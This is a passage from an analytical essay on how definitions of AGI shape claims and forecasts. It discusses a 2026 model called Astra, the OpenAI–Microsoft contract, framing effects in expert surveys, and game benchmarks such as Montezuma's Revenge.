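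Astra's economic scores don't look like those of a system that outperforms most workers, but a percentage on a hard test means little without a human score to compare it with. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Live Science also reports that Astra fell well below Sol in a ranking based on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Both comparisons are with other models, so they don't show whether an employer would get better work from Astra than from a person.

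*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a direct test, the "economic Turing test" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI passes for a given job if an employer tries out its work and hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it passed for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The test would be slow and expensive to run, and awkward for the employers, but it would replace the first "untested" with an answer.

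Astra might well score poorly on the memory part of the cognitive profile, for reasons its critics give, but someone has to test it. Concluding that Astra fails because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories would be the same kind of mistake as crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof.

### The case that AGI is here

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that machines already had human-level general intelligence. We judge other people's intelligence by what they do and say, because we can't look inside their minds, and we don't expect them to be perfect or to know every subject. A person who can hold a sensible conversation about law, solve hard mathematics problems and write a working program plainly has general intelligence, even if they sometimes make silly mistakes.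 On this argument, denying that a machine with the same record has general intelligence holds it to a standard that no human meets.

If that was right in February, Astra only strengthened the case that AGI already existed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts the date much earlier. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well takes broader knowledge than playing chess, because the next word might complete a proof, a recipe or a diagnosis. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability.

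People who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, so human language ability is a poor guide to reasoning. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning as brains do. That seems right, and it explains why a single model can attempt tasks from so many fields. His argument supports generality, but a model can attempt a task without doing it well, so someone who also requires human-level performance can accept his argument and still say that AGI hasn't arrived.

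The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the academics' argument altogether. In a passage quoted in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, he says the argument amounts to an appeal to the Turing test, which can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. His objection matters if "intelligence" means having a mind. It matters much less under the definitions in the table, because a simulated accountant that gets the accounts right has still done the accounts.

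### The case that it isn't

The most persuasive reason to deny that current systems are AGI is that they don't retain what they learn. Even a brilliant new employee would struggle in almost any job if they forgot everything each evening. Forrester's analysts think Astra qualifies as an early and barely competent form of AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. But according to Diario TI, they concede that the learning they observed lasts only one session and that its collaboration is still unreliable.

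Brockman answers that a model can write things down. He told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether memories go into the network itself or into a scratchpad, as long as the system learns and adapts as people would expect. Two years earlier, he said, his field would have insisted on models that could read enormous amounts of text at once, yet notes and a shorter memory had taken them "unreasonably far". He has a point, since people also rely on notebooks, but a doctor couldn't acquire a surgeon's skill just by reading the surgeon's notes. The disagreement is partly about fact, and researchers could test that part by giving a model a month of practice at an unfamiliar job, letting it keep its notes, and seeing whether it improved as much as a person would.

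Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a different complaint about learning. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. This is an odd standard, because it requires a machine to be more economical than people before it counts as their equal. Still, his objection applies to the ARC-AGI-3 result, which doesn't count what a model read in training.

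LeCun made a similar argument against Musk in November. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while car companies have billions of hours of data and still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere without help. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's reply that the teenager had also had 17 years of training. Both have a point. Driving lessons are short because the learner already knows what roads, people and wet leaves are like. LeCun's example counts against the claim that machines can now do whatever people can, but it doesn't apply to definitions limited to mental work, such as Legg's or Mollick's.

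Marcus thinks language models break down when they meet something unlike their training data. His examples, which include image generators that draw five hands when asked for three, come from an October 2025 talk and count against Astra only if it makes the same mistakes. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. But matching Goertzel's abilities would be more than enough under a definition of AGI that requires only those of an ordinary adult.

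### One destination or several?

A metaphor from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes this disagreement seem normal as AGI gets closer. AGI is like a vaguely described destination, and the vagueness matters only on the approach. Someone driving from Edinburgh to London doesn't need to know the street until they reach the suburbs. Suppose a machine will meet one definition of AGI in 2026, another in 2029 and a third in 2032 (invented dates). In 1956, the choice of definition would have made little difference, since all three dates were 70 to 76 years away. In 2026, it determines whether AGI exists now or is still three or six years away.

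*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, argues that "AGI" has no shared referent, meaning that people who use the word are not all referring to the same thing. On this view, Google DeepMind's levels, the ten-domain profile and Chollet's learning efficiency are "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one. The paper compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called *essentially contested concepts*, such as those of art and politics. The words for these concepts both describe something and praise it, so two critics can agree about every brushstroke in a painting and still disagree about whether it is art.

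To show the effect, the paper applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but definitions based on levels of capability, cognitive profiles and efficient learning didn't. The economic verdict was unclear because there was no evidence of machines replacing workers. The paper's single author chose and scored the definitions, and nobody else has repeated the exercise.

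The evidence was also from 2024 and 2025, and the best entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles. Astra's later results would at least be a reason to reconsider the verdict on efficient learning. New evidence can therefore quickly change the answer under one definition, but it can't settle which definition to use.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If Irving's metaphor is right, the definitions should all be met within a few years of one another, and the argument will then fade. If the paper is right, a system could learn new games faster than people for decades without being able to hold down a job. People who have one of these abilities usually have the other, which is why one word was enough. Astra is some evidence that machines can have one without the other, at least for a while, but we can't tell from one model released in 2026 how long that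 will last.

### When a contract depended on the word

For several years, billions of dollars could have depended on whether AGI existed. Microsoft's investment agreement with OpenAI gave it no right to benefit from AGI, so a declaration that AGI had arrived could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology. According to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan describe, the companies set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profit. Under later terms, independent experts had to verify any declaration, and OpenAI had to keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until they did.

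If OpenAI had owed Microsoft 10% of $50 billion in yearly revenue, having AGI verified three years early would have saved it $15 billion (all figures are invented). OpenAI would then have had a reason to favour an easy definition and Microsoft a hard one, even if they agreed on what the models could do. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold can also reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. Musk also had a reason to favour an easy definition, because his lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence.

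In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether anyone had achieved it, were unchanged, but they changed the contract two months later. OpenAI (2026) said the new terms were simpler and would make the partnership more predictable. Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032, but OpenAI can license the same technology to others. OpenAI's payments run until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), who compared the two statements, took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this.

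When Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, he didn't set off a dispute with OpenAI's largest partner, because the companies had replaced AGI with dates in their agreement without settling what AGI was.

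## How far do forecasts move when the definition changes?

Changing the description of AGI can move a forecast by decades, even when the old and new descriptions mean almost the same thing. Forecasters need a description because they have to say what they expect to exist on the date they give. OpenAI and Microsoft could replace AGI with dates in their contract because they only had to agree when licences and payments would end.

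### Every task or every occupation

The clearest example comes from a survey that the research project AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. It asked researchers who had published in six leading AI venues about two milestones:

- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when machines without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".
- *Full automation of labour* (FAOL) exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

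In both cases, respondents were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) combined the survey answers into one forecast for each milestone. In these forecasts, the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50% in 2047, and the chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) reaches 50% in 2116, 69 years later.

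The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) seem hard to reconcile. A plumber's job consists of tasks such as finding a leak, fitting a pipe and calming the customer. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do the plumber's whole job. FAOL should therefore arrive with HLMI, or very soon after. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) calls an earlier version of the two questions logically equivalent.

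The gap also appeared in the first round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in that round put FAOL 122 years away and HLMI 45 years away.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

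Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, companies released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast about five times as much as that year of progress did.

The answers in the last row date from December 2024, but AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The respondents had therefore not seen GPT-5 or Astra. About 10% of the people invited replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The article adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

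Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about FAOL, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. That may have focused them on the jobs that are hardest to automate. Some may also not have thought of physical work until they read "occupation", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

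Another result from the same survey suggests that respondents weren't taking "every task" literally. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years, but a 50% chance of reaching HLMI within 24. They therefore expected one very hard task to take longer than "every task". Both forecasts can hold, since a machine could be better than people at such problems without solving them. But respondents seem to have answered the HLMI question by imagining a generally capable machine, rather than by searching for the last task it would fail.

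One way to test this is to show the same people both questions and ask them to explain any gap between their answers. Someone who still gave dates 69 years apart would have to name an occupation that people could do better even after machines had overtaken them at every task. I suspect that few could, so much of the gap is probably a *framing effect*, a change in the answer caused by how the question is asked.

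### A year or a probability

AI Impacts found a smaller effect from how it framed the question about each milestone. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach fixed probabilities, and the others how likely the milestone was within fixed numbers of years. For HLMI, the first group's forecast reached 50% at 17 years and the second group's at 34.

Adamczewski (2024) reexamined the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, respondents gave a median answer of 20. When asked for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years, their median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

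The forecast date also depends on how researchers combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The published date is the year this average reaches 50%, which isn't necessarily a date that many people expect. If half the respondents were certain that something would happen by 2100 and the other half were certain it wouldn't, the average for 2100 would be 50%, although nobody had given it a 50% chance.

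Adamczewski found that the probabilities people gave for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. His own forecast uses the median probability for each year, because taking the median of people's dates would give the same answer. He also merged the answers about tasks and occupations. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of FAOL by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

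Adamczewski has very little confidence that medians are better than averages here, and moderate confidence that merging the two groups' forecasts is an improvement. Merging makes sense if both groups had the same event in mind. If one group was thinking about what a laboratory could build and the other about robots replacing every human worker, 2073 isn't a good estimate for either. Adamczewski wanted a single result because he found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, so most readers had seen only the earlier of the two.

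### One name for three standards

Before the AI Impacts surveys defined "high-level machine intelligence" differently, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used the term in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose a new term because existing ones, including "artificial general intelligence", would have associated their questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They sent it to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 of a possible 549 responses. The median date given for a 50% chance of such a machine existing was 2040.

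This standard is lower because a machine only has to match a typical person in most professions, not surpass all human workers, and it doesn't have to be cheaper.

Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", which is as ambiguous here as in OpenAI's charter. It could mean most professions on a list or the professions in which most people work.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a third standard. It expands HLMI as *human-level* machine intelligence and requires that machines together perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could therefore fall short on almost a tenth of the tasks and still meet this standard, whereas the AI Impacts definition allows no exceptions.

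Müller and Bostrom's respondents said 2040. More than a decade later, AI Impacts' respondents said 2042 for a much more difficult achievement with the same name. Someone who knew only the name could easily mistake the similar dates for a sign that experts had hardly changed their minds. The two surveys also reached different people, so the comparison can't show how much any particular expert's view had changed.

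### Existing, being in use and changing society

Even a perfectly clear description of a machine leaves open whether the forecast is for its invention or its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

1. *Capability.* A system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that made it.
2. *Deployment.* People have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working.
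3. *Transformation.* The ability is measurably affecting productivity, jobs, security or relations between countries on a large scale.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because the first is usually forecasting what AI will be able to do and the second how its use will change the economy. They disagree only if they expect adoption to take different amounts of time.

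Adoption has sometimes been slow. In American manufacturing, electricity's overall productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might help with its own adoption, shortening the gap further. But 100 million people can try a chatbot without changing how a hospital or a building site works, so early user numbers are weak evidence that the third stage will follow quickly.

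These stages are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts asked only about feasibility. They also use Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI when they report the 69-year gap. That wording makes the gap look more reasonable than it is, because one would expect machines to be able to do "most professions" well before every occupation.

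The right response to a forecast also depends on which stage it refers to. A dangerous ability can cause harm before most people have access to it, so safety measures have to be ready by the first stage. A government planning to retrain workers can watch for the later stages and will usually have more time.

### What the forecasts of 2026 are about

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, it asked the panel about a commercially available system that could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system would be compared with human performance in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

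The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The table lists these dates with others from 2026.

| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| FRI experts | AGI, as the institute defines it | 2050, on a condition explained below |
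| FRI superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| FRI experts | AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours | 2030 |
| FRI superforecasters | The same | 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a company target) |

The most useful comparison is within FRI's panel, because much the same people answered in the same few weeks. The experts put AGI 20 years after a demanding software milestone, and the superforecasters put it 19 years after. Both groups seem to think that much would remain to be done once machines could reliably complete a day's programming.

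The AGI dates assume that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The median date of 2050 therefore applies only if the panelists reach that agreement. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives a rough overall chance of 40%. The experts also put 75% of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians of two separate answers need not fit together exactly.

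The question is also about what panelists will say. Someone who expects AGI to exist in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2050 would be right to answer 2050. According to *Introducing LEAP*, FRI previously corrected a report on a different question after readers noticed that it had presented forecasts of the panel's opinion as ordinary probabilities.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has an unusual definition of an automated coder. An AI company reaches the milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update in 2026 moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier still.

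A company can reach this milestone while engineers still do some of the programming. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software a year with engineers and AI together, 50 with AI alone and 20 with engineers alone (invented figures). It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has reached the milestone, but losing the engineers would still halve its output. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) describes the forecast as the date when AI can fully automate software engineering. Full automation is a harder target and would presumably come later.

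OpenAI's *Research acceleration* post sets March 2028 as a goal and gives no probability of reaching it. A company might choose a goal that its staff think they have a one-in-three chance of meeting, because it helps to focus their work. Such a goal differs from a forecaster's median, which should be too early about as often as it is too late.

Changing the milestone can change which of two forecasters has shorter timelines. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader expects an automated coder sooner than Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland does, but expects *top-human-expert-dominating AI* later. That term means AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

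### One path with four dates

An invented example shows how far definitions alone can separate two people. Suppose that in 2026 machines can do 20% of paid tasks better and more cheaply than a typical worker. The odds that a randomly chosen task is one of these are then 1 to 4. Suppose also that the odds double every two years. If s is the share of tasks that machines can do in year t, then

s ÷ (1 − s) = ¼ × 2^((t − 2026)/2).

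In 2030 the odds are 1 to 1, so machines can do half of the tasks. The final assumption is that employers take ten years to hand over the tasks that machines can do.

| Definition | Point on the path | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do most paid tasks | s passes 50% | 2030 |
| Machines can do more than 90% of paid tasks | s passes 90% | 2036 |
| Machines actually do most paid tasks | Ten years after s passes 50% | 2040 |
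| Machines can do every paid task, apart from one in 1,000 | s passes 99.9% | 2050 |

Two people who agree about every point on this path could still give dates for AGI 20 years apart. The first row resembles OpenAI's charter, the second the 2019 survey, the third a forecast of social change, and the last AI Impacts' definition of HLMI. The real definitions also differ in how well and how cheaply machines must work, which would separate the dates further.

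Much of the delay comes from the word "every". On this path, machines can do 99% of tasks by 2043 but need almost seven more years to reach 99.9%. They never reach 100%, so someone who read "every task" literally would have to answer "never".

The gap also depends on the speed of progress. If the odds doubled every four years instead of every two, machines would be able to do most tasks in 2034 but wouldn't reach 99.9% until 2074. The first date moves by four years and the second by 24. A survey's choice of definition therefore matters more to people who expect slow progress, and for them it can be the most important part of the question.

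### Disagreement that remains

Definitions don't explain all the variation in forecasts, because people who read the same definition and answered in the same format still gave very different answers. Among respondents who were asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years, according to Adamczewski's figures. Among those who were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the middle 70% ran from 10% to 95%.

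Some forecasters may still have understood the definition differently, so a milestone with a sharper definition makes a better test. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. It is much easier to tell whether someone has solved such a problem than whether a machine is generally intelligent, so most of this disagreement must have been about AI rather than about definitions.

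Sarma and colleagues conclude that large differences remain even when people share definitions and information. They point to people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, who still reach very different conclusions. Their study reviews earlier work and was mostly drafted by language models, then checked by people, so this is a judgement about the literature, not an experimental result. But the AI Futures Project offers a small example. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same definition of an automated coder, yet AI Productivity gives Lifland's median as mid-2030, two years later than Kokotajlo's.

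Some of the remaining disagreement is about two questions that a better definition can't settle. The first is whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI or whether researchers need different methods. The second is how much AI will speed up AI research. Progress might accelerate sharply if AI can replace most human researchers, but replacing them would help less if experiments still have to wait for scarce computer chips.

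A forecast can also move a long way without any change in its target. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train a transformative system, using the human brain as one guide to the amount needed. Her median estimate was about 2050. Later analyses updated models of this kind with newer figures for computing and training efficiency, and Sarma and colleagues report central estimates of around 2030. That 20-year shift came from evidence about how fast the technology was improving, and it is as large as the shift between the first and last rows of the invented path.

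### When will machines decide what to learn?

None of the forecasts above is about self-directed learning. Top-human-expert-dominating AI comes fairly close, because it must be able to adapt to new situations and learn new skills, but someone else could still tell it which skills to learn. Sarma and colleagues also list *autonomous goal-pursuit* among the definitions of AGI. This means forming and pursuing complex goals without people specifying the methods. Doing so would often involve deciding what to learn, but a system could pursue a goal of its own using only skills it already had.

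Dupoux and colleagues come closest to giving a date, with their opinion that fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They don't attach a probability to this or say what would count as success.

The forecast date would depend most on how wide a range of activities the system must choose from. If choosing among a few activities on a play mat is enough, Sony's robot dog met the standard by 2007. If a system has to choose from everything a person could learn, it may be decades before any system meets the standard. Forecasters asked only when machines would "decide what to learn" could therefore give dates ranging from the past to the distant future, even if they agreed about the technology.

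A usable forecasting question would need a test. For example, an examiner might tell a system that in 30 days it will have to run a small hotel in an unfamiliar country. The system would get a fixed budget, internet access and permission to contact people, but no syllabus. It might study the tax rules, practise the language or ask hotel owners what usually goes wrong. The examiner would then test it on 50 problems from a hidden list, such as a double booking or a broken boiler.

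A high score wouldn't be enough, because the system might already have known most of the answers. The examiner would again need to compare it with a second copy that followed a random schedule. A third copy could follow a course designed by an experienced hotel manager, to show whether the system chose as well as an expert would have. A group of people given the same 30 days would provide a human standard.

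The forecasters would also have to agree on how many jobs to include, how large the advantage over random lessons must be and who would judge the results. They would need to decide whether engineers could adjust the system during the 30 days, since an engineer who saw it neglecting the tax rules and stepped in would be choosing some of its lessons. And they would have to say whether they were forecasting what a system could do or what its owners would let it do.

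## Have game milestones helped to forecast AGI?

Forecasters can use a game to predict AGI in two ways. They can predict when a program will master the game and revise their AGI dates if this happens early or late, or they can make the game part of their definition of AGI, as the forecasting website Metaculus did with the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. When programs mastered games earlier than predicted, researchers seem to have changed their AGI dates only a little. Including a game in the definition affected forecasts more, because much of the forecast then depended on that game.

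### What researchers predicted in 2016

The first AI Impacts survey covered high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 32 narrower tasks, including several games. For five of them, the table gives the approximate year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of success.

| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of *Angry Birds* better than the best people | 2019 | Programs were still well behind people in 2023 |
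| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar came close in 2019, but didn't use video |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2023 | EfficientZero passed a human tester's score on about half of 26 games in 2021, after two hours |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | 2025 | Agent57 passed the human benchmark on the standard 57 games in 2020 |
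| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | 2034 | AlphaZero needed 21 million games |

The *Angry Birds* entry relies on work by Cheng Xue and colleagues, who tested programs and people on physical reasoning in the game. The game's rules are simple, but a player has to predict how a tower of blocks will fall. Respondents expected programs to master *Angry Birds* three years before *StarCraft*.

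Whether the other forecasts were right depends on how strictly one reads them. AlphaStar came about three years earlier than forecast if one ignores the requirement to use video. Agent57 came five years earlier than forecast if "every Atari game" means the standard set, though the console had hundreds of other games.

The Go question is the most relevant to general intelligence because it limits how much the system can practice. The survey suggested that Lee Sedol might have played 50,000 games in his life, and AlphaZero's 21 million is 420 times as many. Respondents had seen AlphaGo beat Lee a few months earlier but still put a win under this limit 18 years away, so they evidently understood the difference between playing well and learning efficiently.

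Predictions about games are valuable partly because people can check them. Sarma and colleagues list a shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Nobody can yet score a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but researchers can check whether the same respondents were too cautious or too confident about games.

### Did the AGI dates move?

A milestone that arrives on time gives forecasters no reason to change their minds, because they had already allowed for it. An early or late one might, but a single game is a poor guide to the overall speed of AI progress. StarCraft took about half as long as respondents expected, if AlphaStar counts. Someone who concluded from this that all AI progress would take half as long as expected would have cut the 45-year forecast for HLMI to about 22 years, which gives 2038. But *Angry Birds* took more than twice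 as long as expected, and the same reasoning would give 2106 or later.

Researchers don't seem to have treated game milestones as a sign that AGI was closer. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, programs succeeded at StarCraft, Dota 2 and Atari, but the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only from 2061 to 2060. Perhaps respondents thought that these games had little to do with HLMI, or disappointments elsewhere, such as the slow arrival of self-driving cars, might have cancelled out the good news. The surveys don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

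The forecast then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and are a much more likely cause than a notable game result from that year, in which Meta's program Cicero learned to negotiate with people in the board game *Diplomacy*.

The forecasts for individual tasks make it even less likely that games explain the new HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys and found that the predicted dates had moved earlier by only about a year on average. Faster expected progress on the separate tasks therefore can't by itself explain the new HLMI date. Respondents may have changed their minds about how those tasks relate to general ability. AI Impacts also widened the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, so some of the change may reflect who answered.

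The most recent changes to forecasts also have little to do with games. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, described many forecasters revising their dates after a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he complained that many of them were only catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. If he is right, even the timing of a revision can mislead, because the event just before it may not have provided most of the evidence.

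### A video game in the definition of AGI

Metaculus used a game more directly. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defined AGI as a single system that could meet four criteria:

1. *Conversation.* It reliably passes a typed Turing test, or imitation game, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. *Common sense.* It scores at least 90% on a robust set of *Winograd schemas*. These are questions such as what "it" means in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."
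3. *Mathematics.* It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. *Game play.* It learns *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The four abilities must belong to a unified system that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT question or describe what it is doing in the game. This requirement rules out four specialist programs connected together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), success in such different areas would take "some kind of impressive general intelligence", though less than full human intelligence.

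The Metaculus question now has a more modest title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and a second, harder question covers "general AI" without the "weakly". The betting site Manifold has a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires abilities that "at least some humans" have, whereas the weak question describes its tasks as easy for a typical college graduate. Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* summarises the harder question's other requirements.

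| Area | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Typed Turing test | Two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics | At least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 90% on average |
| Programming | None | 90% on interview-level problems from a test called APPS |
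| Action | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |

The harder question replaces the game with a test in which a robot must build a model car, so a system that could do every office job might fail because it lacked good robotic hands. The MMLU requirement is also flawed. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the exam in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, so a system that knew virology perfectly might score below the required 75%.

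### Why *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard

In most Atari games, a beginner can score some points by luck, and reinforcement learning can build on those. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player scores nothing until they reach a key, which requires climbing down ladders, crossing a gap by rope and jumping over a rolling skull. Almost any mistake is fatal. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games in 2015, scored zero in this game.

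As an illustration, suppose reaching the key takes 12 correct choices in a row, and a program acting at random has a one-in-five chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 244 million attempts (5^12). Until then, every attempt scores zero, so the program can't use the score to learn which attempts came closer.

*Go-Explore*, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber announced in November 2018, solves this by remembering where it has been.

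1. It shrinks each screen to a tiny, coarse image, and treats screens with the same image as one place.
2. It keeps a list of places it has reached, with the best route to each.
3. It picks a place from the list, returns there, and tries random actions.
4. It adds any new place to the list, and replaces an old route if it finds a better one.

With the invented figures, a program that could save its position after each correct choice would need about 60 tries, five per choice, instead of 244 million. The first version of Go-Explore returned to a place by restoring a saved game state, which a person at a console couldn't do. Go-Explore then trained a neural network on the successful routes so that it could play when the game varied slightly.

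Go-Explore averaged over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, several times the previous record. When given extra information about the game, such as the character's position and keys, it averaged over 650,000. Metaculus forecasters had expected a similar result. When *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?* (2017) closed to new forecasts in August 2018, they estimated that an AI would reach this milestone in June 2019.

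Go-Explore did not meet the game criterion for weakly general AI. The criterion limits play to 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second, and Go-Explore used more than a billion. Its networks also couldn't explain an SAT answer or hold a conversation. The method beat a famously difficult game by going back to earlier points and trying again, so its success revealed little about general intelligence.

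### Was the game the only thing left?

According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick claimed in February 2026 that AI had already met three of the four criteria, all but the game: GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT.

The details are less tidy:

- *Turing test.* In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but only when the researchers had told it to play a particular sort of person. Without that instruction the figure was 36%. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the Loebner contest itself no longer runs.
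- *Winograd schemas.* GPT-3 scored about 89% on an older set of schemas and 78% on WinoGrande, the harder set that Metaculus gave as an example. OpenAI reported 87.5% on WinoGrande for GPT-4, which was still below the required 90%.
- *SAT.* GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, comfortably above the 75th percentile. Outsiders can't check how many SAT exams were in its training data.

Mollick also named three different models, but the question requires a single model. This is probably the least serious problem, because a good 2026 model should do everything that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could. His claim seems right in spirit, but the results he cited don't establish it under the question's written conditions.

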